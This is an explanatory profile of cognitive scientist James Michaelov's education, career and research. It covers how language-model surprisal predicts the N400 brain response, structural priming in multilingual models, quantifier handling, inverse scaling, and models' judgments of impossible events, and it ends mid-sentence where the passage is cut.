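# James A. Michaelov: education, career and research on language and language models

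## Who is James Michaelov, and where has he studied and worked?

James A. Michaelov is a cognitive scientist who compares how people understand language with how language models predict it. In his papers, a language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. He earned his doctorate at the University of California San Diego in 2024 and then was a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His former laboratory in San Diego now lists him at Oxford.

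According to MIT Libraries' *Postdocs & collaborators*, Michaelov uses language models to understand what the brain does when people comprehend language. He also uses findings from psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people produce and understand language, to describe what the models do. In the abstract for a February 2025 talk on both uses at MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he called language models a "deflationary tool" for studying people. If a psychologist explains an experimental result by crediting people with a special mechanism, and a program that has learned only from text produces the same result, that weakens the case for the mechanism. Decades of experiments on people have also produced thousands of carefully built sentences, and running a model on them can reveal odd behavior that nobody would otherwise have thought to look for.

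### Edinburgh and San Diego

Michaelov first studied philosophy and linguistics at the University of Edinburgh, where he earned an MA with honors in 2017 (a first degree in Scotland) and an MSc in cognitive science in 2018. He then moved to San Diego and joined Benjamin Bergen's Language and Cognition Lab. According to a short profile from those years by CARTA, a center for research on human origins (anthropogeny), he combined experiments with computational methods to study both language comprehension and production. CARTA also supported him with two fellowships, and his doctorate includes a specialization in anthropogeny.

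He submitted his dissertation, *Understanding the role of statistics in the predictive processing of language*, in 2024. It starts from an idea in vision research. People tend to see a shaded disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom as a bump, and the same disc turned upside down as a dent. The usual explanation is that light mostly comes from above, so the visual system interprets the shading based on a lifetime of experience. Michaelov wanted to know whether, and how far, people similarly use the statistics of the language they have encountered to predict what comes next as they read or listen.

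Nine research papers make up the body of the dissertation. Eight were already in print, and the ninth came out in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026. When Michaelov wrote the earliest, published in 2020, he could find only four publications that had compared a word's statistical probability in context with the N400, the brain response at the center of his work, and one of those was an extended version of another. A good part of the research since then is his own.

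Bergen chaired the dissertation committee. Its other members were Seana Coulson, Victor Ferreira, Federico Rossano and Marta Kutas, who with Steven Hillyard first described the N400 in 1980.

### MIT, and the move to Oxford

Michaelov began his postdoctoral post at MIT in September 2024. MIT Libraries' *CREOS welcomes new postdoctoral associates* announced a two-year appointment, funded by a 2023 Mellon Foundation award, at the Center for Research on Equitable and Open Scholarship (CREOS), a research center in the university's library system. He would also work with Roger Levy, a professor in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Hannah Hok Kim, a developmental psychologist who joined CREOS as a postdoc at the same time, had a similar arrangement with Rebecca Saxe in the same department.

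For the CREOS half of the job, he was to develop guidelines for the responsible use of AI systems in science. MIT Libraries says he also builds tools that make language models easier for psycholinguists to use. The other half was in Levy's Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory, a natural place to continue his San Diego research because Levy helped develop the theory that words take more effort to process when they are less probable in context.

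Two papers from March 2026 show the split fairly clearly. Michaelov and Levy (2026) studied eye movements in reading in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, on which Michaelov listed both affiliations and credited a Mellon grant. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) belongs to the CREOS side of the job and gives advice on when scientists can safely draw conclusions from commercial models whose workings are secret. Levy also co-wrote that paper, so the two halves of the job were never completely separate.

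There is less evidence about his current position. The Language and Cognition Lab lists him as a former doctoral student who is "now a postdoctoral scholar at Oxford", but gives no department or starting date. The other records are consistent with a move during 2026. MIT Libraries dates his postdoc from 2024 to 2026. A neuroscience conference program lists him at MIT for a poster on October 1, 2026, but presenters usually supply their affiliations months ahead, so the listing is weak evidence of where he was working that day.

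### The people he works with

Bergen is his most consistent co-author. The two wrote six of the nine dissertation papers by themselves, as well as the October 2026 poster, *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026). Coulson, who is in the same San Diego department, brought experience with recordings of brain activity. She is the last author on *Strong Prediction*, by Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, and Michaelov wrote in his acknowledgements that discussions with her had deeply shaped the direction of his research.

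Four others come from Bergen's laboratory and have since spread out:

- Catherine Arnett works on multilingual language models and is a researcher at EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains and releases open models.
- Tyler Chang studies how people and language models learn language, and is a research scientist at Google DeepMind.
- Sean Trott, whose interests include ambiguity in language, is an assistant professor of psychology at Rutgers University.
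- Cameron Jones, who studies how people infer what a text leaves unsaid and how models persuade, is an assistant professor of psychology at Stony Brook University.

These collaborations have lasted for years. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2022 conference paper by Jones, Chang, Coulson, Michaelov, Trott and Bergen on whether word statistics can account for people's knowledge of what objects are good for. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues, again including Jones and Michaelov, tested 41 models on reasoning about other people's mistaken beliefs. Most of this group also worked with the MIT researchers on the paper on open models. Its last-named author, Micah Altman of MIT, had earlier written about generative AI and open scholarship.

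### Language models and surprisal

The oldest kind of language model works mostly by counting. If the words "salt and" occur 1,000 times in a large collection of text, and "pepper" comes next in 600 of those cases, the model gives "pepper" a probability of 600/1,000, or 0.6, after "salt and". This is an n-gram model, where n is the number of words in the sequence (here three). Its weaknesses are that it ignores any words further back and has no good way to handle a sequence that never occurred in the collection.

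Modern language models are neural networks, and the best-known design at present is the transformer. The network's settings start out more or less random, and training on billions of words adjusts them so that the model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. The output is still a probability for every possible next word, but the network can use a long stretch of preceding text and regularities of grammar and meaning that no simple count would reveal. Products such as ChatGPT add other components to such a model, including hidden instructions and filters. Michaelov's experiments mostly need only the model itself, because they use its probabilities.

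Researchers usually convert the probability of a word into its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of that probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, because 1024 is 2 to the tenth power.

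The logarithm is useful for two reasons. The first is convenience, since the probabilities of successive words multiply while their surprisals add. If the two words above came one after the other, the pair would have a probability of 1/2048 and a surprisal of 11 bits. Surprisals also add across the pieces of a single word, which helps because many models split rare words into several pieces. The second reason is that the logarithm spreads out small probabilities. A word with probability 1/1024 and a word with probability of about one in a million differ by less than a thousandth in probability, but their surprisals are 10 and 20 bits. If readers or brains respond differently to two such words, surprisal can capture the difference, which raw probability can hardly do. It is an open question which scale fits human responses better, and Michaelov devoted the last part of his dissertation to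 it.

According to *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), John Hale in 2001 and, more influentially, Levy in 2008 proposed the theory that the difficulty of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. If so, people should read predictable words faster than improbable ones, and measurements of reading time largely support this.

### The N400 and cloze probability

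Reading time is an indirect measure, since a reader can slow down for many reasons. The N400 is a more direct one, taken from the brain's electrical activity. Electrodes on the scalp record small changes in voltage while a person reads or listens, and researchers align the recordings with the moment each word appeared. Between about 300 and 500 milliseconds after a meaningful word, the signal becomes more negative, peaking at around 400, which is how the N400 got its name. A larger N400 is a more negative one, and less expected words usually produce larger N400s.

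Michaelov adopts the account that the N400 reflects how much of a word's representation in long-term memory the brain still has to activate when the word arrives, so the response is smaller if the context has already activated part of it. In a 2019 experiment by Katherine DeLong and colleagues, for example, participants read sentences such as "The bartender chilled the champagne over some", which nearly everybody would finish with "ice". Neither "hockey" nor "tricks" makes sense there, but "hockey" produced a smaller N400 than "tricks", probably because the context had already activated "ice", which shares some associations with "hockey".

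An absurd sentence doesn't always produce a larger N400. In "Every morning at breakfast the eggs would eat", the word "eat" produces no larger N400 than it does when "boys" replaces "eggs", apparently because eating fits with breakfast. The problem that eggs can't eat shows up in later brain responses. Researchers who use the N400 to measure prediction are therefore measuring something about words and their meanings, and only in part whether the whole sentence describes a possible event.

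Psychologists traditionally measure how expected a word is by showing volunteers a sentence with a gap and asking them to fill it. The share of people who supply a given word is its cloze probability, a measure that goes back to Wilson Taylor in 1953. If 36 out of 40 volunteers write "ice", its cloze probability is 0.9. The method is simple and works well for likely words, but it is imprecise for unlikely ones. With 40 volunteers, the smallest value above zero is 1/40, a surprisal of about 5.3 bits, and every word that nobody wrote gets zero, whether it is unusual or absurd. A language model gives each of those words its own probability.

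Volunteers fill a gap using everything they know, including what they have seen, tasted and done, so a match between cloze probability and the N400 cannot show where the brain's predictions come from. A text-only model's probabilities, by contrast, can come only from text. Language can still carry information about what people see. People blind from birth judge the similarity of colors much as sighted people do, and a 2021 study that Michaelov cites found that the way language models represent colors also lines up with human judgments. Another objection is that the models learn from huge amounts of online text, which is very different from the language a person hears and reads while growing up. Michaelov replies in his dissertation that, whatever their training, the probabilities from n-gram models, older neural networks and transformers all correlate with cloze probability, reading times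 and the N400. This makes them usable as a measure of language statistics, though it does not settle whether the brain arrives at its predictions in the same way.

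## How well do language models predict the brain's response to words?

When Michaelov began his doctoral research, a few researchers had already shown that words with higher surprisal tend to produce larger N400s in ordinary text. That correlation doesn't show which properties of the words cause it. In *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2020) therefore turned to earlier controlled experiments, in which psychologists had changed one thing about a sentence and measured whether the N400 changed too.

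### Eleven earlier experiments

Michaelov and Bergen ran the sentences from eleven experiments in six published papers through two recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a fixed-size summary of what it has read. The smaller network was trained on about 90 million words and the larger on about a billion. Wherever a change to the sentence had significantly affected the N400, they checked whether it also significantly affected surprisal in the same direction.

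Surprisal often followed the same pattern as the N400. "Defendants" is a more typical ending than "sheriffs" for "prosecutors accuse", and it had both a smaller N400 and a lower surprisal. The same was true of "sank", compared with "coughed", after "The boat sailed down the river and". A subtler effect appears after "The student is going to the library to borrow a", where the expected word is "book", and "page", "hook" and "sofa" are all poor substitutes. "Page" produces a smaller N400 than "sofa", presumably because its meaning is related to that of "book", while "hook", which only looks like "book", does not. Surprisal from both networks followed this order. For a similar experiment from 1993, only the larger network separated the related endings from the unrelated ones.

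When a sentence began with "few" or contained "rarely", the difference in N400 between typical and atypical nouns shrank, but the difference in surprisal did not. Surprisal was also too sensitive to grammar. In "The aunt heard that he had won the lottery", "he" had a higher surprisal than "she", though the two words produced about the same N400. "The murder had been witnessing" is ungrammatical, yet "witnessing" produced no larger N400 there than in acceptable sentences, perhaps because the word is so closely associated with murder. Both networks gave it a significantly higher surprisal.

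Michaelov and Bergen concluded that the N400 could not be "entirely captured by exposure to linguistic input alone". They suggested adding a second, shallower mechanism to the models, through which a word would make related words more available regardless of grammar. In papers over the next four years, Michaelov came to doubt that the second mechanism was necessary.

### Transformers, and a contest with human guesses

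The doubt started when Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021), in *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*, compared the transformer GPT-2 with the larger of the two recurrent networks, using recordings from 44 readers. A transformer has direct access to every earlier word within a fixed window, whereas a recurrent network compresses the preceding text into a running summary. Each of 290 sentence openings had four endings. "It's hard to admit when one is" could end with "wrong", the most common completion, or with "incorrect", which few people supply but which is related to "wrong". It could also end with "lonely", which is just as rare but unrelated to "wrong", or with "screened", which makes no sense. The N400 grew in that order. GPT-2's surprisal predicted all three increases, while the recurrent network's did not predict the increase from endings like "incorrect" to endings like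 "lonely".

The team suspected that GPT-2's predictions already contained the kind of association the 2020 paper had wanted to add. Neural language models store each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. The researchers measured how similar each final word's list was to the average list for the words before it. This similarity had a correlation of −0.48 with surprisal in GPT-2, compared with −0.20 in the recurrent network. Adding similarity to the formula that predicted the N400 from surprisal clearly improved it when the surprisal came from the recurrent network, but made no difference when it came from GPT-2. A single process of prediction could therefore, in principle, produce the effects of both predictability and similarity on the N400. The comparison couldn't establish that the transformer design explained the difference between the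 two models, though, because GPT-2 had also learned from roughly ten times as much text.

That study had also found surprisal to be a better predictor than cloze probability, but the comparison was unfair to cloze. The "incorrect" and "lonely" endings had similar cloze values by design, so cloze could not explain the difference between them. In *So Cloze yet so Far*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021) designed a comparison to favor cloze as much as possible. They used public data from an experiment at nine British laboratories, which had deliberately varied how predictable certain nouns were. They dropped every noun that no volunteer had supplied, since all of those have a cloze probability of zero. This left 15,551 recordings of responses to nouns in 94 sentences. They also tried cloze on a logarithmic scale, in case the logarithm explained surprisal's advantage.

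For each of eight models, Michaelov and his colleagues fitted a formula (a regression) that predicts the size of each N400 from the model's surprisal. They compared it with the same formula using cloze instead, by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a formula fits while penalizing extra terms. A lower AIC is better, and by convention a difference of four or more is considerable. Three transformers did better than cloze: GPT-3 by 11.4 points, RoBERTa by 8.4 and ALBERT by 6.5. BERT was 1.4 points ahead, close to a tie. Cloze did better than the other four models, including GPT-2 and both recurrent networks. Adding cloze to the formula for GPT-3, RoBERTa or ALBERT did not significantly improve it, but adding any of these models to the cloze formula did.

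The models beat cloze as psychologists normally collect it, which is a weaker result than beating people's own predictions. About 30 volunteers had completed each sentence, so cloze was a coarse measure, and a test with thousands of volunteers might have done better. People who fill a gap also have time to reflect, while the N400 is over within about half a second. Michaelov and colleagues still recommended using surprisal alongside cloze, or even instead of it, when researchers need to control how predictable their sentences are.

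### The peanut in love

Cloze is only a measurement, so replacing it with surprisal doesn't contradict any theory. The next study tested an explanation that many psychologists accepted. In a 2006 experiment by Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum, Dutch participants read a story about a peanut that was singing and dancing because of a girl he had just met. "The peanut was in love" then produced a smaller N400 than "the peanut was salted". The usual explanation is that readers build a situation model, a mental representation of the characters and events. Once the peanut is a character with feelings, it makes sense for it to fall in love.

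In *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) asked whether a program with no explicit situation model would produce the same pattern. They gave six Dutch language models the original 60 stories, each with an ordinary and an odd ending, and also the last sentences alone. Without the story, every model gave the ordinary ending a lower surprisal. With the story, that advantage disappeared in all six. The human result was stronger because the odd ending had become the easier one. Only two of the models, both Dutch versions of GPT-2, showed a significant reversal.

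The researchers then tried a cruder method. They took three ready-made sets of Dutch word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. With each set, they averaged the vectors for the words in the story and measured how close the average was to the vector for "in love" or "salted". This method ignores word order and makes no predictions, but two of the three sets still produced the full reversal. Words such as "singing", "crazy" and "cute" may simply make "in love" easier to process, regardless of who or what they describe.

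Four of the six language models failed the harder test. But Michaelov and colleagues claimed only that the effect doesn't require an explicit situation model, not that language models in general behave like readers, so a single counterexample is enough. They accepted that people may still use situation models. They also noted that they had matched only the overall pattern and had not tested whether surprisal could predict the individual brain recordings.

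### One explanation for several effects

*Strong Prediction*, the 2024 paper with Bardolph, Cyma Van Petten, Bergen and Coulson, did run that test and had the broadest aim of the series. Theorists disagreed about whether the N400 reflects prediction, similarity between a word and its context, or both. Michaelov and colleagues recorded the brain responses of 50 people reading sentences with the same four kinds of ending as in 2021, and analyzed 500 of the sentences. The two studies share an example sentence and both started from 290 openings, so they probably used the same materials and are not entirely independent evidence.

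The team took surprisal from the largest original version of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (adjustable settings). They compared it with cloze probability, plausibility ratings from at least 30 students per sentence, and two measures of how similar the final word was to the words before it. The figures below show how much each measure improved a formula that otherwise contained only basic properties of the word, such as its frequency.

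| Measure | Improvement in fit (χ²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 surprisal | 126.6 |
| Plausibility ratings | 114.5 |
| Similarity to context (fastText word lists) | 49.1 |
| Cloze probability | 31.6 |
| Similarity to context (GloVe word lists) | 30.6 |

Cloze was again at a disadvantage, because three of the four kinds of ending had values at or near zero. Once the formula included GPT-3's surprisal, adding plausibility or similarity to the context made no significant difference. The effects of plausibility and similarity, which seemed to need separate explanations, could therefore both be effects of predictability, if the measure of predictability was good enough.

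GPT-3's surprisal matched a third effect less well. After "On his vacation, he got some much needed", the best completion is "rest", and "relaxation" is a rare but related one. Volunteers supplied the best completions about 50% of the time and the related ones about 2%, yet the two produced almost identical N400s. GPT-3's surprisal differed more between them than the N400s did. Adding a measure of each word's similarity to the best completion improved the fit slightly, but the improvement was no longer significant after the team corrected for the number of tests they had run. A separate process of association may therefore still play a small part. The team argued that even this would depend on prediction, since "relaxation" can benefit from its link to "rest" only if the context has already activated "rest" or its meaning.

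The paper also did not resolve the 2020 problem with ungrammatical but fitting words. In a 2022 study, Michaelov and Bergen had tested eight transformers on sentences with absurd words from three experiments. These words were almost always more predictable for the models when they were related to the context or to the most likely ending, much as people process such words more easily. In people, an absurd word can also produce no larger N400 than a sensible one, as with the eggs that "would eat". *Strong Prediction* left open whether predictability alone could explain that.

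### The curve that links probability to the N400

These studies mostly used surprisal, assuming that each halving of a word's probability adds the same amount to the N400. A 2024 paper in the journal *Open Mind*, *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, tested that assumption. Surprisal explained differences in the N400 that raw probability did not, but on two datasets raw probability also explained differences that surprisal did not, so neither scale was quite right.

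A compromise worked better: surprisal raised to the power of 0.6.

N400 size ≈ a + b × surprisal^0.6

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. For three words with surprisals of 0, 10 and 20 bits, the two steps between them are equal in plain surprisal, while the second step is almost zero in raw probability. The new formula gives the three words values of 0, about 4.0 and about 6.0, so the second step is about half the size of the first. The brain response still differs between very unlikely and extremely unlikely words, but by less than plain surprisal implies.

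The paper compared the scales on 30 combinations of a language model and a dataset. In 27 of them, the new measure captured everything that surprisal and raw probability could explain, separately or together. In the other three, a formula containing both the new measure and raw probability did at least as well as one containing surprisal and raw probability. This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the shape alone doesn't explain why the brain would respond that way. It is consistent with the view that a word produces a large N400 by default and that a helpful context can only reduce it.

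### The return of recurrent networks

The 2021 explanation of why transformers did so well soon came into question. Engineers had developed two new recurrent designs, RWKV and Mamba, that could compete with transformers of similar size. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared them with a family of transformers called Pythia. The 14 models ranged from about 130 million to 3 billion parameters. All were trained on the same collection of English text, which removed the difference in training data that had made the earlier comparison hard to interpret.

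On each of six N400 datasets, the model with the best fit was a recurrent one. Mamba did better than Pythia at every size on one dataset and had the advantage at most sizes on nearly all the others. The statistics call for some caution, because 14 models give only 14 data points per dataset, and no difference between the designs remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers matched models by how well they predicted text, instead of by size, the recurrent designs did about as well as the transformers. Size had a clearer effect. On four of the six datasets, larger models fitted the N400 significantly better. (Reading times showed a different and more mixed pattern.)

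So a model doesn't need direct access to earlier words to predict the N400 well. This matters for psychology because the two designs resemble rival theories of comprehension. On one theory, memory is so limited that the brain has to compress what it hears or reads almost immediately, rather like a recurrent network. On another, each new word prompts the brain to retrieve earlier words from memory, which is closer to how a transformer works. The N400 data were not enough to show which theory is right.

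### From a good fit to a claim about people

In his February 2025 talk at MIT, Michaelov drew two conclusions from this research. The first, a deflationary argument, was that some effects need no explanation beyond the statistics of language. The second was that language models can support a positive claim about how far people base their predictions on those statistics, "bringing language in line with other cognitive domains", according to the abstract from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The obvious parallel is the vision research that opens his dissertation.

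The deflationary argument is the safer of the two because it requires only that language statistics be sufficient to produce an effect. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) developed it into a general procedure in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*. Researchers who attribute a result to a non-linguistic ability should add surprisal to the analysis and check whether their original explanation still contributes anything. Sometimes it does, as with sentences like "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke", where most people take "it" to be the vase. In experiments by Jones and Bergen, ratings of which event was more plausible explained such choices far better than GPT-3's probabilities alone, and GPT-3's surprisal didn't help explain reading times at all. Because the procedure can produce evidence against the deflationary explanation, the N400 results that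 support it are more convincing. The 2026 paper classes the N400 effects of cloze, plausibility and relatedness to the context as fully explained by surprisal. Its summary has no separate entry for relatedness to the best completion, where the 2024 result was borderline.

A harder objection to the positive claim is that two systems can produce matching results in different ways. People write about the world, so a sentence that describes a plausible event also tends to be probable as text. In *Strong Prediction*, GPT-3's surprisal and the human plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.85. If the brain predicted words entirely from its knowledge of the world, its N400s would still follow surprisal fairly closely. Regression doesn't help much, because when two measures overlap this heavily, the more precise one can predict the N400 better even if the other is closer to the real cause. The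 plausibility measure, an average of some 30 ratings on a five-point scale, is not very precise. Mamba, a recurrent network, and Pythia also fit the N400 about equally well despite working quite differently inside, so a good fit cannot show that either of them works as the brain does.

Michaelov's own papers concede most of this. The 2021 comparison with GPT-2 warned that its results "do not directly demonstrate a specific way" in which the brain implements comprehension. *Strong Prediction* did not treat its models as models of the mind. It preferred a single predictive process as the simpler explanation of the N400, but allowed that two separate systems might produce it. Trott and colleagues likewise wrote that a correlation with human behavior does not mean that language statistics cause that behavior.

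There are still reasons to take the positive claim seriously. People are sensitive to some statistics of language, since common words produce smaller N400s than rare ones. *Strong Prediction* also pointed to a possible link with learning. Training adjusts a language model to reduce the surprisal of the words that come next. Some neuroscientists think the brain learns in a similar way, by comparing its predictions with what it perceives, and on that view the N400 could be a sign of the brain correcting itself. The N400 results fit this hypothesis, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

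A stronger test would use sentences for which text statistics and some other source of expectation give different predictions. *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* (2024), by other researchers, points to such a case. It concerns how the brain works out who did what to whom. According to its full title, surprisal can predict the brain's responses "only if enriched by an agent preference principle", which is roughly a built-in tendency to take a noun as the doer of the action.

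## What do language models learn from text, and where do their predictions fail?

The N400 studies used language models to learn about people. Michaelov has also used psychologists' test sentences to find out what the models have learned, by checking whether they assign a higher probability to the more sensible version of a sentence.

This method involves no questions or instructions, so it works even on a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. It can also reveal knowledge that a model's answers don't show, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has failed to learn something. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) found that models' answers to questions about language were generally worse than the judgments implied by their probabilities.

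### Grammar shared between languages

People tend to reuse a grammatical structure they have just encountered, which psychologists call structural priming. After reading "The cowboy shows an apple to the pirate", a person is more likely than usual to describe the next picture as "The chef gives a hat to the swimmer" rather than "The chef gives the swimmer a hat". The sentences describe different events, so the effect suggests that people store the grammatical pattern itself in some abstract form. Within one language, a simpler explanation is that repeating the word "to" might be enough to produce the effect. That explanation is much weaker if the first sentence is in Dutch and the second in English.

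Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested seven multilingual transformers for structural priming. They used the materials of eight experiments on priming between English and another language (Dutch, Spanish, German, Greek or Polish). Four more experiments tested priming within Dutch, Greek or Mandarin.

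Their own example shows the calculation, with made-up probabilities that are far larger than real ones. Suppose the model first reads "The cowboy shows the pirate an apple". It then gives a probability of 0.03 to "The chef gives a hat to the swimmer" and 0.02 to "The chef gives the swimmer a hat". The version with "to" has this share of the total:

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.60

If the model instead reads "The cowboy shows an apple to the pirate", the two probabilities become 0.04 and 0.01:

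0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80

The priming effect is the difference, 0.20. Using shares removes the influence of anything that makes both chef sentences more or less likely. The calculation for priming between languages is the same, except that the cowboy sentence is in the other language.

All seven models showed significant priming in all four within-language experiments. In six of the eight between-language experiments, most of the models showed the effect found in people. The two exceptions both involved German, where the effect in people was also small.

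Two of the models showed priming from one Greek sentence to another, even though their intended training data contained no Greek. This is probably because every Greek passive sentence in the materials contained the same preposition, so the models only had to predict a repeated word. The same two models showed no priming between Greek and English, which shows why the tests between languages matter.

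Michaelov and colleagues concluded that the models learn grammatical patterns abstract enough to apply across languages, and that these patterns affect the text the models produce. They also acknowledged that a model might instead store a separate pattern for each language and link the two because sentences with similar structures tend to occur close together. Training text in which writers switch between languages could create such links.

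### Sixteen bilingual models

When the team reversed four of the experiments so that the English sentence came first, most models still showed priming into Dutch and Spanish, but few did into Polish or Greek. This could be because the models had trained on less Polish and Greek than Spanish.

In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by training 16 small models. Each learned English and either Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek, with the same amount of text available for each language. Half started with English and half with the other language. Halfway through training, some switched completely to the second language, while the rest continued with a mixture of both.

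The design also addressed a problem in research on people. Priming generally seems stronger from a person's first language into the second, but the second language in these experiments is nearly always English, so researchers can't tell whether the difference comes from the order of learning or from English itself. In the models, priming was stronger into English whichever language came first. Arnett and colleagues suggested that this is because English word order is relatively fixed and carries more of the meaning.

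The results don't fit that hypothesis neatly, though it is a useful one to test on people. Among the models that trained first on English and then on a mixture, priming was significant into Greek but not into Spanish, although Spanish is more like English. The researchers also warned that their supposedly non-English text may have contained some English, which could have strengthened priming into English. The models were also very small, with 124 million parameters each.

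The English–Dutch model that trained on a mixture showed no priming before Dutch training began, and the effect was stable after about 4.9 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Dutch. The models that switched completely to a second language became much worse at predicting the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. But priming from the first language survived in all the Dutch and Spanish models, though in only one of the four that had learned Polish or Greek. This fits the idea that related languages share some grammatical patterns inside the model, and that continued training on one language helps preserve them.

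### "Few postmen carry mail"

A model can learn word order from the form of sentences. The word "few" is harder because it changes what a sentence claims without changing the other words. "Postmen" and "mail" are so closely associated that a model may favor "mail" even after "Few postmen carry".

In *'Rarely' a Problem?* (2023), Michaelov and Bergen tested this on 22 models of up to 175 billion parameters, using 960 sentences from an N400 experiment by Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas. The sentences combined each of 120 phrases such as "postmen carry" with four quantifiers, two like "most" and two like "few", and with either a typical ending ("mail") or an atypical one ("oil"). They counted a model as correct if "mail" was more probable after "most" and "oil" was more probable after "few". Larger models did better with "most" and generally worse with "few". The decline with "few" is an example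 of inverse scaling, in which performance falls as models grow or train longer.

In *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2023) reanalyzed the same probabilities and argued that the test didn't measure understanding of "few". The results looked almost identical with the quantifiers removed, so the larger models might just have learned more firmly that postmen carry mail. Gupta proposed keeping the last word fixed and changing the quantifier. "Mail" should then be less probable after "few" than after "most", and "oil" more probable. Larger models did better on this test, but the best score was only about 61%.

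The two results are compatible. Suppose a small model makes "mail" 10 times as likely as "oil" after both "most" and "few", while a larger model makes it 200 times as likely after "most" and 100 times as likely after "few". The word "few" halves the ratio in the larger model and has no effect in the small one, but the larger model's prediction after "few" is still further from the right one. The original finding therefore accurately describes what the models predict, but it doesn't show that larger models are worse at taking "few" into account.

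Gupta also found inverse scaling for "most" by comparing "Most postmen carry" with "Postmen carry". This result is less convincing because "Postmen carry" already sounds like a general claim, so it isn't obvious that adding "most" should make "mail" more likely. People are not a perfect standard either, since "few" only reduced the typical word's advantage in their N400s.

### Tasks that get harder with training

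Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, asked whether a single model can get worse at a task as it trains. They tested eight Pythia models on 12 tasks for which other researchers had reported inverse scaling with size, meaning that larger models did worse. For each model, they used checkpoints (copies saved during training) from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens.

In one task, the model is told to write a quotation ending in "heavy" and is then given the words "Absence makes the heart grow". It is correct if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". In another task, the model must choose between true answers and popular misconceptions, such as the belief that antibiotics cure viral infections.

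The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, got worse on eight of the tasks. On five, the decline was clear across the Pythia family and steeper for larger models. On the other three, the evidence is weaker because only the largest one or two models declined. A plausible explanation for some of the declines is that a model that gets better at predicting ordinary text also gets better at predicting its clichés and common errors. This explanation fits less well for a task that involves judging whether a bet was wise when a lucky or unlucky outcome suggests the opposite.

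Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks already known to cause trouble, so the declines they found on eight out of 12 tasks don't show how common such declines are. Later evidence suggests that inverse scaling affects a minority of problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it in 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark, among open models with up to 405 billion parameters. It is still sensible for anyone who relies on a model to test it again after an update, as *Emergent Inabilities?* advises, even if its general performance has improved.

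### The brake and the explorer

Earlier studies had found that language models usually give higher probabilities to sentences about possible events than to sentences about impossible ones. But most of the possible events were also typical, and sentences about typical events tend to contain related words. A model could do well by associating "doctor" with "cure", without any information about what doctors can do.

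Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated these cues. Their materials include the sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", with five endings:

- "Doctor" is possible, typical and related to the rest of the sentence.
- "Patient" is possible and related, but not typical.
- "Guest" is possible, but neither typical nor related.
- "Medication" is impossible, because a medication can't discover anything, but it is related.
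- "Stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

The researchers compared these endings two at a time, using 154 sentence pairs for each comparison. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among 40 base models. A score is the share of pairs in which the model assigned the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Range of scores |
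|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% |

When the impossible ending was "stamp" and the possible one was "guest", most models did fairly well. When "medication" replaced "stamp", every model scored below 50%. A model makes the same error, preferring an impossible ending to a possible one, when it gives a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "explorer". In Mandarin, with 57 pairs per comparison, the best of 25 models scored exactly 50% on the hardest comparison.

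Larger models did no better. Gemma 2 9B had the lowest English score, 16.8%, while BLOOM 560M, with about a sixteenth as many parameters, scored 41.3%. In the Pythia family, training improved performance on the five easier comparisons but never raised performance on the hardest one above chance. Word frequency also affected the results, but relatedness still had an effect after the researchers accounted for frequency.

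The study covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a person or animal could do. A deeper problem is that a sentence's probability depends on its topic and on how common its words are, as well as on whether the event could happen. A model might therefore contain information about possibility that its probabilities obscure.

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in the activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes a sentence. They took pairs of sentences from different categories, such as one describing a probable event and one describing an impossible event, and subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's. They averaged these differences over many pairs to get a direction that separates the two categories. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence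 lay further along that direction.

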